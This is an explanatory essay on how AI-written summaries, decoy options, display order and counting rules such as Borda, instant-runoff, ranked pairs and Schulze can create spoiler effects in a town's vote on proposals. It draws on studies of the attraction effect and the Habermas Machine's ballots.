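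| All three options together | Read only the text about the park and housing | Read the whole summary |

Everyone would rank the options they saw, and the researchers would compare support for the park against housing. The two sets of voters who don't know about the car park differ only in what they read about the park and housing, so any difference between their rankings comes from the summary. To measure the car park's direct effect on voters, the researchers would compare the two sets who read the same text about the park and housing, since only one of them sees the car park. The voters who read the whole summary show what would happen in a real vote with a joint summary.

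A joint summary might contain a sentence such as "the park would cost more than the car park", which the researchers can't show to people who aren't supposed to know about the car park. They could tell the model to avoid naming one option when describing another, but the test would then miss some of the direct comparisons that make joint summaries useful. They would also need several summaries of each kind, because with only one, a chance choice of words could look like an effect of the car park.

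### Rules for writing the summaries

Since this test is missing, a town has to choose its rules mostly by reasoning about how a spoiler could arise.

The simplest safeguard is to summarize each option separately, giving the model only that option and the comments about it. The town can then save its summaries of the park and the housing and reuse them when someone proposes a car park. This prevents every change in wording described above, because the model's input doesn't include the car park when it writes about the other two. The safeguard only works if the town limits the length of each summary and not their combined length. If 12 proposals share 1,200 words, adding a thirteenth still takes words from the others.

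With separate summaries, readers have to compare the options themselves, and they have more to read as the list grows. The summaries also repeat arguments that several options share. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) notes that people tend to treat related sources as if they were independent, which makes them too confident. If two near-identical park proposals each have a summary that mentions flooding, residents might count the same argument twice. The second park proposal could then affect the vote even though adding it left the other summaries unchanged.

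Giving every option's summary the same length prevents one option from getting three paragraphs while another gets a sentence. Enríquez and colleagues hold that every participant should have an equal opportunity to be heard, but treating people equally can conflict with treating options equally. If 95 residents comment on a park and five on a library, dividing the space in proportion to the comments gives the library 5% of it. For a vote, dividing the space equally between the options makes more sense, since the ballots will show how many people support each one. The drawback is that a complicated proposal loses detail that a simple one doesn't need.

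Equal length doesn't guarantee equal emphasis. Alessa and colleagues tried a similar rule within individual product reviews, using Llama 3 8B. The model summarized the beginning, middle and end separately, giving each about a third of the summary's length. The summaries then resembled all parts of the original more closely (an average similarity of 0.910 instead of 0.843), but the share that favored early text rose from 7.0% to 15.1%. When the researchers instead told the model to be unbiased and cover every part, that share was 22.9%. A town should therefore check the summaries' content as well as their length.

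Fixed headings, such as cost, benefits and main objections, would stop a new option from changing the terms of comparison, just as fixed criteria do when a model scores the options. The town should choose the headings before it sees the proposals, because anyone who chooses them later can favor an option by picking headings that suit it. Some proposals will have important benefits that don't fit, so the town could add a short section for anything else. None of the studies above tested headings, so it's unclear whether headings would make summaries fairer or just more uniform.

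Links from each claim to the comments behind it would let residents check whether the model invented something or changed the tone of the comments. Software could also confirm that every linked comment exists. But links can't reveal an omission, because a missing sentence about flooding has no link. To catch omissions, the town would need to publish the comments that the summary doesn't link to and have someone read them. That could be a lot of work, and people who wrote in privately might not want their comments online.

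Supporters of an option are more likely to notice what its summary leaves out. The town could ask a few of them how well the summary reflects their perspective, as Zhu and colleagues asked their judges, and let them point out errors and omissions. The Habermas Machine's critique round is encouraging, since participants preferred statements that used their critiques. Using a language model to check the summary would take less effort but be less reliable. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the correlation between untrained models' judgments and people's never exceeded 0.4.

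Supporters also have a reason to exaggerate, so the town should keep the length limit and have someone else check the facts in their corrections. It could also ask opponents to check the section on objections. Ideally, supporters should review only their own option's summary, before they see the others. If the park's supporters can rewrite their text in response to the car park's, the description of the park will again depend on which other options are on the list. If nobody is available to check an unpopular option's summary, the town could ask the person who proposed it.

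## Showing the options to the people who will vote

Even if every proposal has a fair summary, the town still has to put the summaries in some order on a page or screen. How residents feel about two proposals can depend on what else is shown and where each one appears.

### Three effects of a third option

Researchers have concentrated on three context effects, known as the similarity, attraction and compromise effects. Suppose a shopper is choosing between a six-pack of beer that costs $1.80 and has a quality rating of 50 out of 100, and one that costs $2.60 and has a rating of 70. Neither is better on both counts. What a third beer does to this choice depends on its price and quality:

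| Added beer | Effect | What tends to happen |
|---|---|---|
| $1.90, quality 52 | Similarity | It takes buyers mainly from the $1.80 beer, which it resembles |
| $1.80, quality 40 | Attraction | Hardly anyone buys it, but more people choose the better beer at the same price |
| $3.40, quality 90 | Compromise | The $2.60 beer is now in the middle and gains buyers |

The beer with quality 40 is a decoy. The beer it helps is called the target, and the remaining one is the competitor. The target dominates the decoy, which means it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. The competitor doesn't, because it costs more than the decoy.

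The similarity effect is largely a form of vote splitting, and ranked ballots can correct for it. Someone who switches to the $1.90 beer may still prefer the $1.80 beer to the $2.60 one, and a ranking would show this. The other two effects change people's preference between the original options, and no counting rule can undo that. In the town, adding the expensive housing scheme turned a 55 to 45 win for the park into a 51 to 49 win for the original housing scheme. A second town, where 51 residents had preferred that scheme all along, could submit identical ballots. A counting rule has to pick the same winner from identical ballots, so any rule that chose the park in the first town would also choose it in the second, against the majority's original preference.

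The attraction effect also conflicts with most mathematical models of choice. Luce's rule and elimination by aspects disagree about how much an added option takes from each of the others, but under both, it can't make any of them more popular. This condition is called regularity. If every option in list A is also in a longer list B, then for any option *x* in A:

P(*x* chosen from A) ≥ P(*x* chosen from B)

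### The first attraction experiment

The $1.80 decoy comes from the experiment that made the attraction effect famous. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose among beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, camera film and television sets. The students knew only two numbers about each option. The researchers tried four decoy placements for each kind of product, and the target's share rose in 18 of the 24 cases. The average gain was 9.2 percentage points, although only about 2% of choices went to a decoy.

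The effect depended on how the decoy was worse than the target. In terms of the beers above, the most effective kind of decoy had the target's price and a lower quality rating, and it gained the target 13 points on average. Lowering the decoy's quality further, to 30, added nothing. A decoy worse on both price and quality gained the target 8 points, and one with the same quality but a higher price gained it only 4.

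A beer rated 40 may widen the range of ratings, making the gap between 50 and 70 look smaller. Or people may compare options in pairs and favor the target because it easily beats the decoy. The researchers doubted that the wider range was the full explanation, since the extreme decoy had no more effect than the moderate one.

Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. The target's share was 53%, compared with 56% the first time. Huber and colleagues think the difference was small because many students repeated their earlier choices.

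Herne (1999) found that decoys influenced people even when they chose between gambles for real money, so the effect isn't limited to hypothetical choices. Castillo, using higher stakes and stricter controls, also found the effect in risky choices, but it was smaller than in earlier studies.

### Failures with realistic options

For three decades, most demonstrations followed the same design, with two numbers for each option. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, tested whether the effect survives when people can see, taste or imagine what they are choosing. They ran 38 studies:

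| How people learned about the options | Tests | Significant attraction effects |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 5 | 4 |
| Numbers plus a picture or description | 5 | 2 |
| At least one attribute seen or experienced directly | 27 | 0 |

(The researchers' tally leaves out one of the 38 studies.)

In one study, people chose between a 73% chance of winning $197 and a 28% chance of winning $516. The decoy was a 23% chance of winning $507. When the researchers wrote the probabilities as numbers, adding the decoy raised the share of people who chose the riskier gamble from 14% to 28%. When they drew each probability as the shaded part of a wheel, adding the decoy raised that share only from 24% to 26%.

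Sometimes a decoy hurt the option it resembled, which the researchers call a repulsion effect. Adding a brand called Duck Fart Spring Water lowered the share of an ordinary spring water from 70% to 52%. This was the only statistically significant repulsion effect in the 27 realistic tests. In a study of television sets, a decoy with a poor picture raised the share of the set it resembled from 33% to 57% when people saw quality ratings, but lowered it from 53% to 35% when they saw sample images. That drop wasn't quite statistically significant, and in a repeat with about 4,000 people the decoy had no clear effect on choices based on images.

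Frederick and colleagues also failed to reproduce Dan Ariely's popular demonstration with subscriptions to *The Economist*, in which a decoy raised the target's share from 32% to 84% in a class of business students. *Nieistotne alternatywy wyboru mają znaczenie* (2019) credits that demonstration with reviving interest in the effect. So the best-known example is probably a poor guide to the effect's usual size.

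### When a decoy works

Huber, Payne and Puto replied in 2014 that many of the failed tests had not met the conditions the effect requires. A decoy is unlikely to work if people already strongly prefer the target or the competitor, if their preferences differ widely, or if they can't tell that the decoy is worse than the target. The decoy also mustn't be so bad that it puts people off or so good that many choose it.

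Trendl, Stewart and Mullett tried to meet these conditions with films in *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice* (2021). They picked pairs of films that each participant liked about equally, added a similar but less appealing film as the decoy, and still found no effect. This is strong evidence against the idea that Frederick and colleagues had just picked unsuitable products.

The largest recent test found the opposite, but with simpler options. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, had 2,293 people in the US choose among apartments, cars, laptops and other goods, each described by two attributes. They registered the design before collecting the data. The main test had 24 conditions, which combined two kinds of display (numbers or bar graphs), two layouts and all six orders of target, competitor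 and decoy. The attraction effect was significant in 23 conditions, and in the other it was in the same direction but not significant.

On average, people who didn't pick the decoy chose the target 60% of the time. Each of the two main options was the target about half the time, so the figure would have been 50% if the decoys had no effect. The target's share was 62% with numbers and 58% with bar graphs, and changing the layout made no difference. The order mattered more, with the share reaching 66% when the decoy came first and the target second, but only 56% to 57% when the competitor was between them, perhaps because this made the target and decoy harder to compare.

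These results can mostly be reconciled. A bar graph is still a picture of numbers, and anyone can see that one bar is shorter than another, but it isn't as obvious that one film is better than another. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* (Brendl, Atasoy and Samson, 2022) similarly distinguishes visual attributes that differ in quantity from those that differ in quality. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) reports four experiments with shapes. It attributes inconsistencies in earlier findings to whether the target looked better than the decoy by a wider margin than the competitor did. The probability wheels don't fit this account well, though, because people read them easily and hardly ever chose the decoy.

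If this is roughly right, an AI assistant could make a vote more vulnerable to decoys by making the options easier to compare. Suppose the housing proposals arrive as letters and drawings, and the assistant turns them into a table with columns for cost and number of flats. Residents can then easily see that the expensive scheme is worse than the original on both. The table is useful, and hiding the costs would be a bad way to prevent a decoy effect. Instead, the town could drop the expensive scheme before anyone sees the table, if its proposer agrees that it has no advantage over the original.

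Many residents will already have firm views about parks and housing, so a decoy would probably sway fewer of them than it did students choosing between unfamiliar beers. Even a few could still decide a close vote.

### Candidates and policies

Pan, O'Curry and Pitts reported an attraction effect among voters in *The Attraction Effect and Political Choice in Two Elections* (1995). Kaisa Herne's *Decoy alternatives in policy choices* (1997) examined both the attraction and the compromise effect, with policies as the options. These studies are more relevant to a town than studies of beer, but they are old, and Hasan and colleagues' large replication covered only consumer goods. Researchers have to rely on surveys and experiments because nobody can hold the same election twice, with and without a candidate.

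An option can still influence a choice after it is withdrawn. In experiments by Hedgcock, Rao and Chen (2009), people who were first offered an option and then found it was unavailable chose differently among the remaining options from people who had known from the start that they couldn't choose it. The researchers think the lost option changed how much weight people gave to different criteria. Their title asks whether Ralph Nader's entry and exit could have helped Al Gore, the reverse of the usual story about Nader as a spoiler.

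Residents who had compared the two housing schemes on cost per flat might keep thinking about it after the town withdrew the expensive one. A proposal that the town publishes and then withdraws could therefore be a spoiler without ever appearing on a ballot.

### Recommendation lists and shortlists

Online shops and streaming services use recommender systems to choose which items to show together. In *Minimization of Decoy Effects in Recommender Result Sets* (2012), Teppan and Felfernig argue that the systems of the time took no account of decoys. They propose a method for calculating which items on a results page are likely to make others look better, and for reducing the effect, and they report a user study that supports it. A town could do something similar if its proposals had a few numerical attributes, but this would be harder with proposals written in prose.

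Researchers know much less about decoys in lists that a whole group sees. Discussion might weaken a decoy's effect, since one resident could point out that the expensive scheme is irrelevant. It could also strengthen the effect by giving everyone the same easy argument for the original scheme. A shared list, like a shared summary, also pushes everyone the same way, whereas shoppers who see different pages see different decoys, whose effects partly cancel out.

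An item's position matters too. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims and colleagues secretly swapped the top two Google results, and people still clicked more often on whichever came first. People evidently trusted the ranking as well as their own reading of the results.

This trust can cancel the benefit of having a person choose from an algorithm's shortlist. Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias model this situation in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023). An algorithm ranks *n* items and shows its top *k* to a person, who picks one. The algorithm and the person both make mistakes, and the aim is to pick the best item. If *k* is 1, the algorithm decides alone, and if *k* is *n*, the person does.

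Suppose there are three contractors for the park, and one is the best. The algorithm and a town official each rank that one first 60% of the time, second 30% and last 10%. Their mistakes are independent, and neither consistently prefers one of the other two contractors. If the algorithm shows the official its top two, the best contractor is on the shortlist 90% of the time. The official then prefers it to the other one 75% of the time (the 60% when it is their first choice, plus half of the 30% when it is their second). Together they pick the best contractor 67.5% of the time, compared with 60% for either alone.

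Donahue and colleagues study an algorithm that shortlists some of *n* items for a person to choose from. For one standard model of noisy rankings, they prove that when the two are equally accurate, some shortlist of between 2 and *n* − 1 items lets them do better together than either would alone. A more accurate party can also gain from working with a less accurate one, within limits. But if the person starts from the algorithm's order and departs from it only through their own mistakes, the pair always does worse than if they hadn't collaborated.

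This model assumes that one option is truly best, so it suits choosing a contractor better than deciding between a park and housing. It also leaves out context effects, since in the model the official's opinion of two contractors doesn't depend on whether a third is on the shortlist. Still, it gives a town a reason to hide an algorithm's ranking of the shortlist.

### Order on ballots and search pages

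Elections provide better evidence about order than about decoys, because some places vary the order of the names. Since 1975, California has set the order for statewide offices by randomly drawing the letters of the alphabet. Ho and Imai used these draws to study elections from 1978 to 2002 in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (2008). In general elections, the order had a significant effect only on minor-party candidates and candidates in nonpartisan races. In primaries, every kind of candidate gained from being first, and the order might have changed the winner in about 9% of races.

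Miller and Krosnick, in *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes* (1998), also found order effects in 48% of the 118 races they examined in Ohio, where the order varies between precincts. Being listed first gave candidates an advantage of about 2.5 percentage points on average. Meredith and Salant, in *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects* (2013), found that candidates listed first in California city council and school board elections won office four to five percentage points more often than they would have without order effects. This advantage was larger in races with more candidates.

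The difference between general elections and primaries suggests that order matters less when voters have another cue, such as a party label. Proposals for a plot of land have no party labels, so a town vote is probably closer to a primary. The town might also have more proposals than a typical election has candidates.

Search results can have a larger effect, at least in experiments. *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME) and Its Possible Impact on the Outcomes of Elections* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the US and India. Participants read short descriptions of the candidates, said whom they preferred, and then used a mock search engine. One group saw pages favoring one candidate at the top, another saw pages favoring the rival, and a third saw a mixture. Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings could shift the preferences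 of undecided voters by 20% or more, often without the voters noticing the bias.

This percentage measures the growth in the number of people who support the favored candidate, so if 50 out of 100 supported that candidate before searching, a 20% shift means 60 did afterwards. It also applies only to undecided voters. The American participants were choosing between candidates in an Australian election whom they knew very little about, and the effect was smaller among Indian voters during their own election. Critics, including the computer scientist Katharina Zweig, have objected to extrapolating from these results to the outcomes of real elections, where people have other sources of information and many have already made up their minds.

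The experiments are more convincing as evidence that order matters when people know little and have one source, which could well describe residents reading about 12 proposals on the town's website. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2017), Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues repeated the experiment with new participants and found a shift of 39%. A warning that the ranking was biased reduced the shift to 22%, and a more detailed warning reduced it to 14%. Only a ranking that alternated between pages favoring each candidate eliminated it. So a note telling residents that an AI system chose the order would probably help, but changing the order would help more.

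### How an added option changes the order

An order effect can occur with a fixed list of options, so it is not in itself a spoiler effect. But adding an option usually moves others down the page, which means a single new proposal can cause both effects.

Suppose 43 residents firmly prefer the park, 47 firmly prefer housing, and ten have no strong opinion and choose whatever comes first. The town counts first choices:

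| Order on the page | Park | Housing | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park, housing | 53 | 47 | – |
| Housing, park | 43 | 57 | – |
| Car park, park, housing | 43 | 47 | 10 |

Swapping the park and housing changes the winner without adding an option, so there is no spoiler. When the car park is listed first, it takes the ten votes the park had gained from that position, and housing wins. The car park is now a spoiler, even though nobody has a firm preference for it.

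If the ballots are rankings, recounting them without the car park may or may not reveal this. Suppose the ten undecided residents rank the options in page order. With the list in the last row, they rank the park second, so deleting the car park gives the park their votes again and it wins 53 to 47. If the assistant instead re-sorts the whole list by income when the car park is added, housing moves above the park. The ten residents then rank housing second, and deleting the car park leaves housing ahead by 57 to 43. In that case, the recount does not show that the park would have won if nobody had proposed a car park.

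The same proposal could also act as a decoy. Listing the expensive housing scheme directly above the original, with the park below both, makes the original look like good value and pushes the park down the page. In Hasan and colleagues' experiment, the attraction effect was strongest when the options appeared in the order decoy, target, competitor.

### Choosing a display

Giving each resident the proposals in a different random order is the easiest protection. In the example above, the ten undecided residents would divide about evenly between the options. Housing would win by about 52 to 48 without the car park, and would still lead if it were included. The main drawback is that people can't refer to "the third proposal" in a discussion, and a printed guide won't match everyone's screen. For a paper ballot, the town can print several versions with the proposals in rotated order.

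Randomizing the order of the options doesn't remove a decoy's effect. Hasan and colleagues found an attraction effect in each of the six orders when they combined the other conditions, so randomizing only averages the effect's strength across orders. Keeping a suspected decoy away from its target might weaken the effect, but the town would have to know which proposal was the decoy, and whoever made that judgment could abuse it.

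In a paired comparison, a resident who sees only the park and the original housing scheme can't compare either with the expensive scheme, unless they have already seen it in another pair. Each resident's first comparison is therefore the most informative about context effects, and it makes sense to choose that pair at random. With 12 proposals there are 66 pairs, which is too many for most people, so each resident would judge only a few. The town would then need more residents for a reliable result, and it wouldn't have a complete ranking from anyone. The order within each pair still matters and should also be random.

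Having residents rate each proposal on its own page is less work, and it makes direct comparisons harder, which should weaken an attraction effect. But people remember what they have just rated. Frederick and colleagues give the example of someone who puts a hand in a bucket of hot water and then judges two cooler buckets to be closer in temperature than they otherwise would. Similarly, rating a very expensive proposal first could bring the ratings of two cheaper ones closer together. Showing the proposals in random order would at least spread this effect across them. Ratings also produce ties, and residents may use the scale differently from one another.

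The town could also have residents vote before they see an AI system's ranking of the proposals, and again afterward. This protects the independent judgment that made collaboration worthwhile in Donahue and colleagues' model, and the difference between the two votes gives some idea of the ranking's influence. That difference would probably understate the influence, because people tend to repeat their earlier choices, as the students in the beer experiment seem to have done. To measure it better, the town could show the ranking to a random half of the residents before the second vote and compare the two halves.

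Hiding the ranking does not stop a decoy already on the list from influencing voters, and voting twice takes more effort. If the town can hold only one vote, the best simple choice is probably to leave out the AI's ranking, show the proposals in random order, and let residents rank them. For a close decision with a suspected decoy, it would be worth asking a random sample of residents to compare the two leading proposals before they see any others.

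## Choosing the rule that counts the votes

After residents rank the proposals, the town needs a counting rule to turn the rankings into a decision. That rule determines how much a duplicate proposal affects the result and which other losing proposals can change it.

### How four rules count the same ballots

The Borda count, instant-runoff, ranked pairs and the Schulze method all use more of the ranking than plurality voting does. The three proposals from the shortlist example can show how each works. There, 35 residents rank the proposals A > B > C, 33 rank them B > C > A, and 32 rank them C > A > B. A beats B by 67 to 33, B beats C by 68 to 32, and C beats A by 65 to 35.

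The Borda count gives an option one point for every option below it on each ballot, so here a first choice is worth two points and a second choice one. A gets 70 points from its first choices and 32 from its second choices, a total of 102. B gets 101 and C gets 97, so A wins by one point.

Instant-runoff, the rule Burlington used, drops the option with the fewest first choices, moves each of its ballots to the next choice on that ballot, and repeats until one option is left. C has the fewest first choices, 32, so it drops out. Its ballots all go to A, which beats B by 67 to 33.

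Ranked pairs, which Tideman invented, sorts the head-to-head results by margin and accepts them one at a time, from largest to smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted. B's win over C has the largest margin (36 votes), so the rule accepts it first, followed by A's win over B (34 votes). C's win over A (30 votes) would complete a cycle, so the rule skips it. The final order is A, B, C.

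The Schulze method uses the same margins but compares chains of wins. A chain's strength is the smallest margin in it. A has no direct win over C, but A beats B and B beats C, which makes a chain from A to C with a strength of 34. The chain back is C's direct win over A, with a strength of 30. A also has the stronger chain against B (34 against 30, since B can reach A only through C). An option wins if its strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as that rival's strongest chain back, so A wins.

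All four rules elect A, with B as a spoiler, because C would beat A if B weren't there. Some spoiler is unavoidable in a cycle, but the rules differ a lot on other ballots. Ranked pairs and Schulze always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one, while Borda and instant-runoff sometimes don't.

### Copies can help as well as hurt

In the town's first vote, a second wording of the park proposal split the park's support and let housing win. Under the Borda count, a copy can have the opposite effect. Suppose 55 residents prefer housing to the park and 45 prefer the park. With two options, housing wins by 55 points to 45. Someone then submits a second park proposal, which everyone ranks just below the first:

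| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Housing | Park 1 | Park 2 |
| 45 | Park 1 | Park 2 | Housing |

Housing now gets 110 points, the first park 145 and the second park 45. The first park wins, although 55 of the 100 residents still rank housing first.

Each housing supporter still gives housing a one-point lead over the first park, but each park supporter now gives the first park a two-point lead over housing, because the second park is ranked between them. More copies would widen that second lead further. If 90 residents preferred housing and 10 preferred the park, nine extra park proposals, all ranked below the first, would be enough to make the first park win.

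How a voting rule handles similar options matters more when a language model writes them. Tideman had to find a real classmate to nominate, but a resident with a chatbot can produce nine versions of a proposal in a minute. To help their own side, the resident would write versions of the other side's proposal under plurality voting and versions of their own under Borda.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people, the size of a typical Habermas Machine group. Three prefer blue to red and two prefer red to blue, so blue wins. If green is added and everyone ranks it directly below red, red wins with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2. The paper is about the reward models used to train language models, which share this weakness.

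### A spoiler that is not a copy

Instant-runoff passes both of these tests. If the town counted the 100 ballots in the table that way, housing would win at once with 55 first choices. In the town's first vote, it would have dropped one park and passed its ballots to the other. It can still produce spoilers that aren't copies, as it did in Burlington. Suppose a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing candidate (L, C and R) are running, and 100 voters rank them like this:

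| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | L | C | R |
| 35 | R | C | L |
| 25 | C | R | L |

C has the fewest first choices and drops out. C's 25 ballots go to R, who beats L by 60 to 40. If L had not run, L's 40 supporters would have ranked C first, and C would have beaten R by 65 to 35. So L is a spoiler, and L's supporters get their last choice because L was on the ballot.

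L is not a clone of C or R, because a quarter of the voters rank R between L and C, and most rank C between L and R. Ranked pairs and Schulze would both have elected C, who beats L by 60 to 40 and also beats R.

C and R are clones on these ballots, even though 65 voters prefer C to R and 35 prefer R to C. Every voter ranks L either first or last, so nobody ranks L between C and R.

### Clone independence and composition consistency

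Under Tideman's condition, clone independence, deleting one of a set of clones must not change which options outside the set win or whether one of the clones wins.

Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, justify this condition by picturing each option as a point on a map of voters' concerns. If two options occupy the same point, nobody has a reason to rank a third between them. A good rule should choose the same point however many options occupy it. Zavist and Tideman present the condition as a weaker form of full consistency when the list of options changes. No practical rule can achieve full consistency, because majority preferences can form cycles.

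Instant-runoff meets the condition, and the vote between L, C and R doesn't contradict this. With all three running, one of the two clones, C or R, wins. If either withdraws, the other still beats L by 60 to 40. The condition doesn't rule out L, who isn't a clone, deciding which clone wins.

Composition consistency also requires the rule to elect the clone it would choose from a set of clones alone, if that set would win when treated as a single option. Instant-runoff fails this requirement because it picks C when the only options are C and R, but picks R when L is also present.

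Schulze fails too, though less obviously. Suppose we add A2, a copy of A that every resident ranks next to A, to the earlier cycle among A, B and C, and residents prefer A to A2 by 60 to 40. A's direct win over A2 has a margin of 20, but the chain from A to A2 through B and C has a strength of 30. A2 has the same results against B and C as A does, so an equally strong chain runs from A2 back to A. Schulze therefore declares a tie between A and A2, even though most residents prefer A. Ranked pairs skips C's wins over A and A2, then accepts A's win over A2, and elects A.

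| Rule | Clone independence | Composition consistency | Always elects a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | No | No | No |
| Borda | No | No | No |
| Instant-runoff | Yes | No | No |
| Schulze | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ranked pairs, with suitable tie-breaking | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For a town that gets several drafts of one proposal from a model, the difference between the two conditions could be important. Clone independence ensures that the number of drafts doesn't affect whether the town builds a park. It doesn't ensure that residents get the version of the park they prefer. The town can fix this by holding a separate vote among the drafts if one of them wins. (Neither condition protects a minority that loses every head-to-head vote.)

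### Ratings and lotteries

A town could also use scores instead of rankings. If every resident scores each proposal from 0 to 10 without comparing it to the other proposals, removing a losing proposal leaves every other total unchanged, so the count can't produce a spoiler.

But people often score options relative to the others on the list, giving the best one the highest score and the worst one the lowest. Suppose the 55 housing supporters give housing 10 and the park 0, while the 45 park supporters do the reverse. Housing wins by 550 to 450. If someone adds a worse park proposal, housing's supporters might give that one 0 and raise the first park to 2. The first park then wins by 560 to 550. Recounting without the worse park would not reveal the cause, because the first park would keep its 2s.

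Tessler and colleagues, who designed the Habermas Machine, also considered adding up how much each participant would like a statement, as an earlier system had done. They explain that this approach assumes one person's strength of feeling can be compared directly with another's. It may also reward participants who exaggerate how strongly they feel. The designers instead turned the model's predictions into rankings.

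Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend a rule called a maximal lottery, which picks the winner at random, with probabilities set so that no other option or mixture of options would beat the lottery on average in head-to-head votes. If there is a Condorcet winner, it always wins. In the cycle among A, B and C, the probabilities are 36% for A, 30% for B and 34% for C. Adding A2 wouldn't change these, and A2 would have no chance of winning, because it does as well as A against B and C but loses to A.

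This solution suits a language model, which can vary its answers across many people. It is harder to recommend for a decision about a single plot of land, because residents might well object to a draw, and deleting B would still raise C's chance of winning from 34% to 100%.

### When a few voters separate the copies

Exact clones are rare when many people vote, because two options stop being clones if even one person ranks another option between them. Delemazure proved in January 2026 that clone independence doesn't always give nearly the same protection when nearly everyone ranks two options together.

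The first proof uses three options. Suppose 101 residents vote as follows:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Park A | Park B | Housing |
| 50 | Housing | Park B | Park A |
| 1 | Park A | Housing | Park B |

Only one resident separates the two parks. Park B and housing are exact clones, because every resident ranks park A first or last. Suppose a rule treats both pairs as clones and follows the majority whenever two options remain. If park A wins, deleting it should make park B win, but housing beats park B by 51 to 50. If park B wins, deleting it should make housing win, but park A beats housing by 51 to 50. If housing wins, deleting it should make park B win, but park A beats park B by 51 to 50. The rule breaks one of the requirements whichever option it chooses. Adding residents equally to the two large groups can make the share who separate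 the parks arbitrarily small.

This result is less serious than it sounds, because there is no spoiler. Any rule that elects the Condorcet winner would choose park A here, and would still choose it if either loser were removed. The rule fails only because park B can't win when park A is removed. Delemazure thinks requiring park B to win may be too demanding, given that the one resident who separates the parks in their ranking puts one first and the other last.

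He therefore also tried a weaker condition, under which it is enough if at least one of the two near-clones can go without changing whether one of them wins, or which other option does. With four or more options, instant-runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze all fail even this. His example for instant-runoff looks like this with 101 residents and the town's proposals:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
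|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Park A | Park B | Library | Housing |
| 24 | Park B | Park A | Library | Housing |
| 24 | Housing | Park A | Park B | Library |
| 25 | Library | Housing | Park A | Park B |
| 2 | Park A | Housing | Park B | Library |
| 2 | Park B | Housing | Park A | Library |

Only the last four residents rank another option between the two parks. With both parks on the ballot, housing has 24 first choices and drops out first, and its ballots go to park A. The library drops out next, and its ballots also go to park A, which beats park B by 75 to 26. If only one of the parks is on the ballot, it starts with 50 first choices, housing with 26 and the library with 25, regardless of which park it is. The library then drops out first, its ballots go to housing, and housing wins by 51 to 50.

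Adding a second park that almost everyone ranks next to the first therefore keeps the first from losing, even though the rule is supposed to be immune to copies. Even with 10,001 residents, four who rank another option between the two parks would be enough to cause this.

The example for ranked pairs and Schulze needs 13 voters who separate the two near-clones in their rankings, again no matter how large the electorate is. Both rules elect one of the near-clones when both run, but elect an outsider if either withdraws.

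These examples depend on extremely close votes. In the instant-runoff example, housing misses the second round by one vote and would win the final round by one vote. Even with a million voters, no margin in the other example exceeds 12 votes, except between the near-clones.

If we move park B next to park A on every ballot that separates them, the parks become exact clones, so under a clone-independent rule, deleting park B can't affect whether a park wins. But deleting park B leaves the same ballots whether or not we moved it first. So park B can change whether a park wins only if moving it on those few ballots would also have changed that result. In a town with four such ballots and a lead of several hundred votes at every stage, it can't.

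Delemazure also found cases where the weaker condition holds. With three options and a single winner, instant-runoff meets it if at most a third of voters separate the pair, and ranked pairs and Schulze meet it no matter how many do. With more options, any rule that elects Condorcet winners meets it whenever a Condorcet winner exists. Ranked pairs and Schulze also meet it if no head-to-head vote is tied and the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat every option outside it, has at most three options. Delemazure cites studies of real elections that found that most large elections have a Condorcet winner and that the rest usually have a Smith set of at most three.

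The weaker condition still allows one of the near-clones to be a spoiler, as long as the other isn't. It is an open question whether any sensible rule meets this condition for near-clones in every election with four or more options.

### Recounting the Habermas Machine's ballots

How often a losing option changes the count depends on how people vote. The Habermas Machine experiments offer some of the best evidence on AI-written options, because participants themselves ranked the statements and PrefLib, a public collection of voting data, has published the ballots. According to *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, the designers chose the Schulze rule partly because it resists strategic voting.

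Delemazure analyzed 2,581 of these votes, each with five participants and four statements. At least two statements were exact clones of each other in 36.5% of the votes, compared with 17.3% of a million sets of random ballots of the same size.

The similarity of the statements probably explains part of the excess, but many groups also agreed closely on the whole ranking. If all five participants submit the same ranking, every statement counts as a clone of the ones ranked next to it, even if one argues for a policy and the next argues against it. The 36.5% therefore doesn't measure how often the model repeated itself.

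Delemazure then recounted the votes under different rules and deleted losing statements one at a time. For comparison, he did the same with 1,070 local elections in Scotland and 48 figure skating competitions, where judges' rankings served as ballots. The table shows how often the result survived the deletion of any loser:

| Rule | Habermas Machine votes | Scottish elections | Skating competitions |
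|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 74% | 68% | 96% |
| Borda | 78% | 84% | 96% |
| Instant-runoff | 90% | 93% | 100% |
| Ranked pairs | 95% | 98% | 100% |

(The caption in Delemazure's paper describes these as the shares that break the condition, but they are the shares that satisfy it. Ranked pairs and instant-runoff score 100% for exact clones in the same table, as they should.)

Under plurality, at least one losing statement would have affected the result in about a quarter of the Habermas Machine votes, compared with about 5%, or roughly 130 votes, under ranked pairs. Delemazure left out Schulze, the rule the groups actually used, because he expected it to behave much like ranked pairs. If he is right, a losing statement affected the result in about 5% of the real votes.

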